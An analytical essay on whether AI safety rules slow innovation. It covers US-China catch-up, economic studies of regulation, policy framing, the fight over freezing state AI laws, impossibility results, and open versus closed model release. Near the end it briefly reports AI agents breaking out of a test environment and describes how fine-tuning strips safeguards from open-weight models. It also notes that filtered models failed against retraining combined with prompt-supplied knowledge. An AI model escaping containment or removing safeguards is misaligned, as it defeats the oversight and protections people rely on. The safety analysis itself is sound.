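How soon Chinese labs would catch up depends on how much a rule slows American labs. If it made American progress 5% slower permanently and Chinese labs kept their pace, they would close the seven-month gap in 140 months, or almost 12 years. With a 25% slowdown, they would need only 28 months. Chinese labs might slow down too, because some of their capability comes from the US through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, according to *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026). If Chinese progress slowed by half as much as American progress, catching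 up would take twice as long in both cases.

Abiri's evidence on the second premise is mixed. To show that China regulates AI too, he cites Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which reportedly waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment. That is nearly as long as the gap between the two countries, so the example also shows that a safety rule can slow a company considerably. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documentation, which suggests that much of the delay came from how the review worked.

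His pharmaceutical example also concerns how regulation is designed. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms changed the process. A well-run review is therefore much faster than a badly run one, but a company that faced no review would have launched sooner still. Some of his other evidence is less relevant. He presents a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. He also cites IBM's report that data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but that result comes from the company's own programme.

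The third premise is the hardest to test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's model well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with such attacks. The American lead may therefore have given American defenders some time, and American safety rules would not have improved a Chinese company's safeguards.

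Racing does not necessarily give defenders more time. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If that lag stays the same however fast the leaders move, faster progress brings dangerous capabilities to everyone sooner and still gives defenders only four months to prepare. Speed helps only if it widens the gap or defenders use the new models well. Abiri accepts that even a short lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, such as the ability to secure critical infrastructure.

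The case for giving up safety rules depends on all three premises, so it is a weak argument against regulation in general. A particular rule could still slow innovation, and by how much has to be measured.

### What researchers have measured

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules could prompt companies to find improvements that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. The modest version of his hypothesis is that rules lead to more innovation of some kind, and the strong version is that companies end up better off.

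There is some support for the modest claim that regulation can encourage innovation. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) compared American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on complying with pollution rules rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%, but its patents did not clearly increase. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) had a better comparison, because the European Union's carbon market covers only plants above certain sizes. It matched companies that owned such plants with similar companies that did not. The carbon market raised the regulated companies' low-carbon patents by as much as 10%, with no fall in their other patents.

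The strong version has less support. Abiri cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb as confirmation that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". But Cohen and Tubb analysed competitiveness rather than innovation, and the most common result in the studies they pooled was no statistically significant effect.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021) that French labour rules reduce innovation. Companies face many extra rules once they have 50 employees, so a company with 49 has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow. The researchers found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold, and that companies there respond less to new demand. This drop is direct evidence of the effect, but their estimate that the rules lower total innovation by 5–6% depends on a model of the whole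 economy. Nearly all the loss was in small improvements rather than radical inventions.

AI laws can create the same incentive. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and places extra duties on its developer. A developer might stay just below that threshold to avoid them. This would waste effort if the threshold were arbitrary, but if models above it were more dangerous, discouraging developers from building them would be part of the law's purpose.

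The largest measured loss comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce app use by about a third in the long run. Because the law affected a store that developers used worldwide, they had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes to the store could explain part of the fall. They also did not put a value on the privacy that users gained.

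An app market is a poor guide to how compliance costs would affect frontier AI labs, which have far larger budgets. A $100,000 compliance bill can close a one-person app business but is only 0.001% of a lab's $10 billion budget. A frontier lab would suffer more from delay than from paperwork. A rule that covers only the largest developers could therefore avoid most of the harm that Janssen and colleagues found and still slow those developers in the AI race.

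Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as people found ways around it. This is good evidence that a sudden ban disrupts work, but it is little evidence about the invention of new models or the effects of audits and testing, which leave the product available. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so any study of their effect on innovation can cover only a short period.

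### The "false choice" and cheap safeguards

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford argues that people wrongly blame Europe's digital rules for its lack of technology giants. As Abiri summarises her argument, compliance costs money, especially for small companies, but fragmented and shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets matter far more. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before the GDPR, which supports her argument.

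Her argument is about digital rules, not regulation in general. Bankruptcy, immigration and labour law are regulation too, and the French study found that labour rules do reduce innovation. A comparison of two continents also can't show how much the GDPR added to a gap that already existed. Digital rules could explain little of Europe's lag and still have halved the number of new apps.

Herbosch accepts that rules can slow innovation and asks which kind slows it least. He separates substantive requirements, such as minimum accuracy or human oversight, from procedural ones, such as documenting tests and keeping records. Substantive requirements can rule out whole techniques, while procedural ones mostly leave developers free to build what they like. He argues that procedural requirements still provide much of the benefit of regulation. People injured by an AI system usually can't prove that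 the developer was careless, because the developer holds the evidence or never kept it. If the law requires records, injured people can use them to support claims under existing liability law.

Herbosch therefore criticises both the EU AI Act and the failed American proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. A company can obey the Act and still face claims under the differing liability laws of member states, so it bears the cost of compliance without gaining much certainty. Under the American proposal, courts would have kept applying older law to AI and could have reached different answers in different states. Herbosch wants narrow duties attached to existing law, an approach he calls a "Pareto principle", after the rule of thumb that 20% of the effort brings 80% of the result.

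The proposal is plausible, but Herbosch argues from the structure of the law and does not measure what record-keeping costs or how much harm it prevents. Researchers could measure both by comparing companies just above and below the threshold of a documentation law, as Aghion and colleagues did with French employers. His approach also relies on liability, which is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. A developer with $10 billion in assets would lose all of it whether it caused $20 billion or $2 trillion in damage.

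*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) applies the "false dichotomy" argument to developing countries. It recommends, among other things, that they pool scientific talent and test models in local languages. Such tests could well improve both safety and capability, since a model that misunderstands Swahili is less safe and less useful for people who speak it.

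A Brookings commentary co-written by Sumaya Nur Adan gives examples from three countries. A ransomware attack in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. The Philippines spent over $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated, and the commentary treats it as a failure to consider local risks. In Kenya, the security of the mobile payment service M-PESA helped persuade people to use it.

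These cases show that safety failures can be expensive and that trust can help a technology spread. They don't show how often safety spending pays for itself, because they were chosen to illustrate the argument. M-PESA also fits poorly with the case for detailed rules in advance, since Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments. The commentary puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of their GDP, "or $4.12 billion", which cannot be right because $4.12 billion was only about 0.15% of Africa's GDP.

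### Where the minimum standard falls

A weak safety rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a creator that develops a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The creator then invests in safety, and the specialist can add more before the product goes on sale.

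In the simplest version, which considers only safety, the payoffs are

Creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety the creator builds in and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the creator gets a share δ of it. Each company's safety costs rise with the square of the amount of safety work it does, scaled by the constants c₀ and c₁.

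Suppose r = 2, both cost constants are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each then earns β₁ minus the square of its own safety work. (Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split, but a fixed one makes the mechanism easier to see.)

| Minimum standard | Creator's safety work | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
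| 0.8 for the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 for the specialist | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the creator, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the creator and the specialist each do 0.5 units of safety work, and the product reaches 1.0. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.8, the creator can skip safety work and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The creator saves more on safety work than it loses in revenue, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

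In this example, the rule backfires when the standard is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the creator earns more by doing its usual safety work, so nothing changes. Above 1, the product becomes safer, but the specialist does nearly all the work and earns little or nothing.

With a standard for each company, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. They had been doing less safety work than was in their shared interest, because each paid the full cost of its work but received only half the revenue. The standards commit both to doing more. Laufer and colleagues find similar results when the companies also choose how well the product performs. In one of their examples, with specialists in three fields, a standard for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two. Adding a standard for the creator avoided this and raised safety without reducing performance.

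The shared gain depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they would pay nothing extra, neither company would do safety work voluntarily. A standard then could not backfire in this way, but it would cost both companies money without benefiting either. The model therefore applies better to a medical chatbot that hospitals will buy only if it is reliable than to protection against a catastrophe whose victims are not customers. It also suggests that regulators who place duties on the hospitals and banks that use AI should not exempt the companies that train it.

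### Cruise and Waymo

Safety affected robotaxi companies' access to a market. In August 2023 California let General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week by the following spring. Researchers at Waymo reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers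 would have had.

The comparison suggests that a safety failure can delay a company far longer than careful testing would. But the companies also differed in funding, technology and management, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of safety. Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, so its treatment of regulators may have mattered as much as its overall record. Both companies needed permits, so their histories don't show how quickly either would have grown without them. To measure that, researchers would need to compare many companies in states with different rules.

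### Safer AI without slower progress

Some opponents of a slowdown also want more safety work. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, September 2026), Daniel Castro calls for serious investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability. He argues that more capable AI could help researchers find software flaws, test safeguards and understand how models work, so holding capability back would limit some risks but also the tools for managing them.

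Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Castro sees no empirical basis for such estimates, because there is no record of AI causing such events from which to calculate a rate, and the scenario requires a long chain of assumptions. He compares it to fears that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the world or that a particle collider would create a black hole. But the missing record is also no reason to be confident that the risk is tiny, and his examples leave out warnings that proved correct.

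His proposals would probably improve on the current situation, and AI agents have already helped to invent alignment methods. As with waiting periods, whether the proposals avoid a slowdown depends on what happens when a model fails a test. If failure blocks the release, each failed test slows the country down somewhat.

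## Does either/or framing change what people decide?

Bradford and Herbosch both argue that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. Even if they are right that better options exist, the framing may not be why governments miss them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people overlook options that would leave everyone better off. Most of that work is not about AI, so its value here depends on how closely the people and decisions studied resemble those in governments and AI labs.

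### Negotiators who assume a fixed pie

When two people haggle over price alone, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. When they negotiate over several issues, both can often gain if each gives way on what matters less to them. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people nevertheless start out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who understood the other side's interests did better, and those who worked them out early earned more than those who took longer.

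This assumption could lead negotiators to miss the earlier bargain over chip controls and a training limit, which left both countries better off. The United States lost 3 units on the chips and gained 5 from the limit, so an American negotiator who assumed a fixed pie would guess that China gained 3 and lost 5, a net loss of 2. The negotiator would then expect China to refuse the package and might never propose it.

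Negotiators can fail to agree on an outcome even when both sides want it. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes a simulated negotiation over eight issues, including two on which both sides had identical preferences. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such failures and found them pervasive.

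Politicians can make the same assumption. During the Cold War, Congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Soviet Union would accept an arms treaty only if it served Soviet interests, and that such a treaty couldn't serve American interests. Bazerman also reports a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger that nearly isolates the effect of framing. They asked two groups to judge the same arms reduction proposal and changed only the leader named as its source.

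| Supposed source | Favours the Soviet Union | Favours both equally | Favours the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Reagan | 27% | 45% | 27% |

The terms were identical, so the name alone doubled the share of respondents who thought the proposal favoured the Soviet Union. Some of that suspicion is reasonable, because when a rival proposes something, that is evidence that it suits the rival. The respondents also weren't negotiating a treaty and had no staff to analyse the proposal.

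Professional negotiators have more chances to correct a mistake than people in experiments do. Thompson and Hastie found that most learning happened in the first few minutes, and diplomats may talk for months. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found that people also start with weaker fixed-pie beliefs when more than two parties negotiate, which is encouraging for multilateral summits but not for two-party talks between Washington and Beijing. However, governments often hide what they value most, which makes it harder for the other side to learn. Researchers also set the payoffs in an experiment, so they know when a pair has missed a better deal, whereas nobody has a table of payoffs for the United States and China.

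### Decisions with only one option

Organisations often consider only one option. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them in public agencies. He interviewed the people involved and followed each decision for two years. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of cases. The success rate was 70% in those cases, compared with 56% in the others.

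One air-conditioning company spent eight years trying to build a part for a solar heat pump. Its chief executive never looked for a design without that part or for another way to provide efficient heating. Nutt thinks managers behave this way partly because they want to seem decisive and because the press and their superiors sneer at anyone who commissions a study first. Ministers and the heads of AI labs face the same pressure, and Nutt's results varied little between public and private organisations.

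But Nutt measured success by whether the organisation adopted a decision and stuck to it. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it. By that standard, a lab's decision to race would count as a success if the lab kept racing, regardless of what happened to everyone else. Nutt also didn't randomly assign managers to consider more options, so the managers who considered more may have had more time or better staff.

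Most of the decisions concerned everyday matters such as equipment, staffing and pricing, which an organisation can largely settle by itself. But a lab that lists five alternatives to racing may need its rivals' consent for four of them. Listing more options would help most with choices the lab controls, such as how to train for safety without losing much capability.

### Doubting that both sides can gain

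A voluntary purchase normally benefits both sides, since either could have refused. *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) tested whether people see it that way. The study analysed answers from 86 people recruited online, who read about 12 everyday exchanges, such as paying $15 for a haircut or swapping soy sauce for vinegar, and rated how much better or worse off each party was afterwards. Of these people, 88% judged that at least one exchange produced no overall gain.

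That figure makes the belief sound more common than it was, because one such answer out of 12 was enough to count. On average, participants gave that answer for 30% of the exchanges. The rate was 16% for services, 23% for goods and 53% for barter.

Johnson and colleagues then gave two new groups a reason for each exchange. One group read detailed reasons, while the other read only that the buyer "wanted" the item, which is true of almost any purchase. The share who saw at least one exchange without an overall gain fell to 41% and 39% in the two groups. Even saying only that the buyer wanted the item therefore seems to have changed how people judged the same deal, although some of the difference could come from comparing separately recruited groups. In *Win–win denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) extended the work to four main studies and eight supplementary ones, and again found that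 people thought buyers were less likely to benefit than sellers.

Readers of *Win-Win Denial*, an Econlib blog post about the research, suggested a simpler explanation. Participants may have thought the buyer was making a mistake. Someone who thinks $30 is too much for a shirt can understand that the buyer wanted it and still believe she is worse off.

The larger problem with applying this to AI is that a race is not a voluntary exchange. A lab can lose customers to a rival without agreeing to anything, so an official who sees part of the AI contest as zero-sum may be right. The research applies more directly to how voters judge an agreement, so a government that wanted public support for a deal with China might do better to explain what each country wants from it.

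### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

AI researchers have their own either/or dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its strongest critics were researchers who also worked on reducing AI's harms. They thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored damage companies were already doing.

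*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, the full version of a 2024 conference paper by Bristow and colleagues, describes the two stereotypes behind the dispute between AI "ethics" and AI "safety" researchers. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and considers talk of powerful AI to be hype. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the claims about powerful AI.

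Stereotypes aside, the safety and ethics camps do disagree about whether someone could eventually build AI that nobody can control. People close to the safety camp generally expect so, while people close to the ethics camp consider it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Changing the wording wouldn't settle this disagreement, which affects how much money and regulation each side thinks the problem deserves. But both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. Outside auditors, for example, can check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

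Companies can benefit from the split even if the danger of extinction is real. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful and can draw attention away from copyright or surveillance.

Bristow and colleagues rely heavily on press articles, blogs and social media in their paper, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every claim. They warn that the binary could lead to deadlock over regulation, but they do not identify a policy that failed because of it. They recommend testing disputed claims, including the claim that the two causes compete for attention and resources.

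### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated several risks.

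The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table compares ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, between people who saw the same headlines and the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
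| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If catastrophe headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42, and it did not recur in the larger third study. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, that drop was just short of statistical significance, and only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

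This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But the critics' complaint is also about research money, newspaper space and legislators' time. A funder with one grant has to choose between the two dangers, even though a participant can rate both highly. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

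The choice of message may still affect how much the public cares. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

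### How a survey question can create a trade-off

Suppose 20 of 100 voters care only about AI safety, 20 care only about innovation, and 60 want both equally. If a pollster makes them choose one, perhaps 35 of those 60 will pick safety and 25 will pick innovation.

| Question | Safety | Innovation | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which matters more? | 55 | 45 | Not offered |
| Which matters more, or do both matter equally? | 20 | 20 | 60 |
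| Do you want more safety? Do you want more innovation? | 80 | 80 | – |

The same voters look evenly divided in the first row and largely in agreement in the other two. A politician who saw only the first result might conclude that any safety law would anger almost half the public. Real surveys show a similar pattern. In the earlier polls reviewed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI when asked which they feel. But a substantial share choose "equally excited and concerned" when pollsters offer that answer.

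Separate questions can mislead in the opposite direction, because respondents can say they want more of everything without having to choose. To learn what people would give up, a pollster has to describe a specific trade-off, such as delaying new AI products by six months in return for halving the chance of a serious accident. A fair question would also mention any option that achieved the same reduction without the delay.

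Different wording can change poll results without changing anyone's values. To find out whether it also changes policy, researchers could give legislative staff the same AI bill, with the same estimates of its costs and benefits, and tell a randomly chosen half that the country must choose between safety and winning the race.

### The ten-year freeze on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI, according to CFO Dive. Supporters presented this as a choice between innovation and a patchwork of state rules. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take the power to regulate AI away from the states for this reason. Companies like these stood to gain most from the framing, because Congress had no general AI law ready to replace the state rules.

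Senators discussed several options in between. One Senate version would have denied money from a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund to states that regulated AI. Ted Cruz, who led the negotiations, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn on a five-year freeze. It would have let states protect children online and artists' voices if their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn, a longtime advocate of children's online safety, backed out and joined Democrats in moving to delete the freeze, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Senate voted 99–1 to delete it on 1 July.

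The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz was among the 99 even though he had been trying to save a version of the freeze until the deal collapsed. Either/or framing also doesn't explain the outcome well, because the senators were considering a compromise and couldn't agree on its terms. The House vote is weak evidence too, because members voted on the budget bill as a whole.

Within hours, Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, proposed a third option: a federal framework that would advance American leadership in AI and still protect consumers. Knowing about this option did not lead Congress to enact it. By November, Republicans were circulating a new version of the freeze (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state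 AI laws in court.

Members of Congress kept adding options in 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive.

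A federal minimum would protect people in states with weak rules, but it would not give companies the uniformity they asked for, because states could still set stricter rules. Describing the choice differently can't remove that logical conflict. Congress could set a national standard as strict as the strictest state's, but companies that wanted lighter rules would then have reason to oppose it. Different wording in 2025 might have brought the federal minimum into the debate sooner, but it probably wouldn't have produced a majority for it, since Congress had still not passed such a law by the end of November 2026.

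### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by then the possibility of AI destroying humanity had come up in the White House and Downing Street. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm and also praised AI's opportunities. Participants at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, listed safety, innovation and inclusivity as joint goals.

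France named the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. It widened the agenda to include work, culture and AI in the public interest, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and added that this didn't mean dropping all safety concerns, but that governments had to focus. Taken literally, he was claiming that safety and opportunity compete for attention, which is weaker than saying that a country can't have both.

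The framing suited American technology companies, whose treatment by European regulators Vance criticised in the same speech. It also suited a host that was looking for investors. Vance argued instead that safety rules can benefit large companies, which sometimes ask for them to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

The main joint decision in Paris was whether to sign a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security, so a simple contrast between safety and opportunity can't explain both refusals.

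The speech did not cause the change in American policy either. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI safety order three weeks earlier, on his first day in office. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about winning the race, but it also backed government tests for national security risks and research on understanding and controlling AI models. Trump and the AI companies signed their safety accord in September 2026, two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment. Events like that probably influenced the administration more than a summit's title did.

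The new framing may have mattered more for the agenda. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris meeting. Governments could have used that deadline to compare the frameworks in public and question companies that had fallen short. One session would have been enough to start, and it could have been held without displacing the investment announcements.

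## Conflicts that remain under the best known options

Describing a choice better doesn't remove the conflict when every available option means giving up something important. There are general arguments that AI will always involve some choices like this, whatever methods researchers invent.

### Arguments that some trade-off is unavoidable

The simplest argument that safety and capability can still conflict is that a safety requirement rules out some ways of reaching a goal. For almost any goal, and almost any AI agent that pursues it safely, there is probably another agent that would achieve more of it unsafely. Safe agents are a subset of all possible agents, so the best safe agent can at most match the best agent overall, and it does so only if the best agent overall is safe.

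The argument needs only weak assumptions, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, and perhaps nobody knows how to build the better, unsafe agent. It also leaves safety out of the goal. Suppose a safe agent earns a company $100 million a year, while an unsafe one earns $120 million but has a 30% chance of an accident that wipes out the year's earnings. The unsafe agent earns $84 million on average, so the company prefers the safe one. If the accident would harm only outsiders, the company prefers the unsafe agent, and its interests then conflict with everyone else's.

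A more practical argument is that developers can make any advanced system safer in several ways, each of which makes it less useful past some point. They can test it for longer, require people to approve more of its plans, restrict its access to money and the internet, or make it follow laws and customs more strictly. Some testing helps capability, because developers learn how their system works, but further testing takes staff and computing power away from the next model.

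If every safety method has a setting that trades capability for safety, having one is no reason to reject a method. A developer should reject a method only if it rules out capabilities that no extra time or money could make up for, and leaves the system too weak even to help with safety research. Otherwise, a smaller loss of capability is better, because more companies will accept a loss of 0.1% than a loss of 80%. A setting is also easier to enforce if inspectors can see it. These trade-offs will probably always exist, but many developers could still improve both safety and capability before they have to choose between them.

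### A proof about systems that never make a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at a human level, meaning that it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

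The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Suppose an AI system, A, judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

1. If A answers "G stops", G runs forever and A is wrong.
2. If A answers "G never stops", G stops and A is wrong again.
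3. An accurate A must therefore decline to answer, and G then stops.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that G stops, but A cannot give that answer without making it false.

This version assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question, but the full proof needs neither assumption. Training A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program around the retrained system.

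The theorem covers only systems that never make a mistake, so it does not apply to one that makes a single mistake in a billion answers. Relaxing this definition of accuracy doesn't always avoid the problem, because Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose probabilities need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth for every program. They say that accuracy is related to reliability and, in some situations, to safety. But a system can make harmless mistakes and still be safe, or tell only the truth and still help someone build a weapon.

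The human advantage is also narrow. G is a puzzle built around A, and someone could build a similar puzzle around a person's answers. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of other problems. They extend the proof to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. That task matters more for safety, but the proof again shows only that the checker will fail on some programs.

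*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) makes a related argument that a trustworthy human-level AI must be able to say "I don't know". Declining to answer prevents mistakes but can also withhold correct answers. Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but can be certain about only 70 of those answers. To avoid all 10 mistakes, it must decline 30 questions, including 20 that it would have answered correctly. A model that judged its uncertainty better would lose fewer correct answers, and neither paper rules out that improvement.

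### Open and closed models

A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Open release lets outsiders study and improve the model, and keeps a few companies from controlling access. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards, often with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. A company that keeps its model closed can monitor use and block dangerous requests.

Graded release gives different users different levels of access. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

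Someone then has to decide who qualifies for the restricted version. Suppose 1,000 honest researchers and 10 attackers apply, and screening rejects 50 of the researchers and 9 of the attackers. This is much safer than admitting everyone and much more useful than admitting nobody. But stricter screening to catch the last attacker might reject another 200 researchers.

Screening can't protect an open model, but its developer can keep some dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged any document with at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". In one version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as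 training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering. A filtered open model is therefore safer than an unfiltered one and no less useful to people who don't need that biology.

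The protection has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since their relatively harmless dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no model withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much a larger filtered model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

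Filtering dual-use knowledge out of training data still creates a conflict, because vaccine researchers lose that knowledge along with attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give trusted users a database of the missing material. The developer of an open model can do this too, but can't stop others from supplying the same material to attackers.

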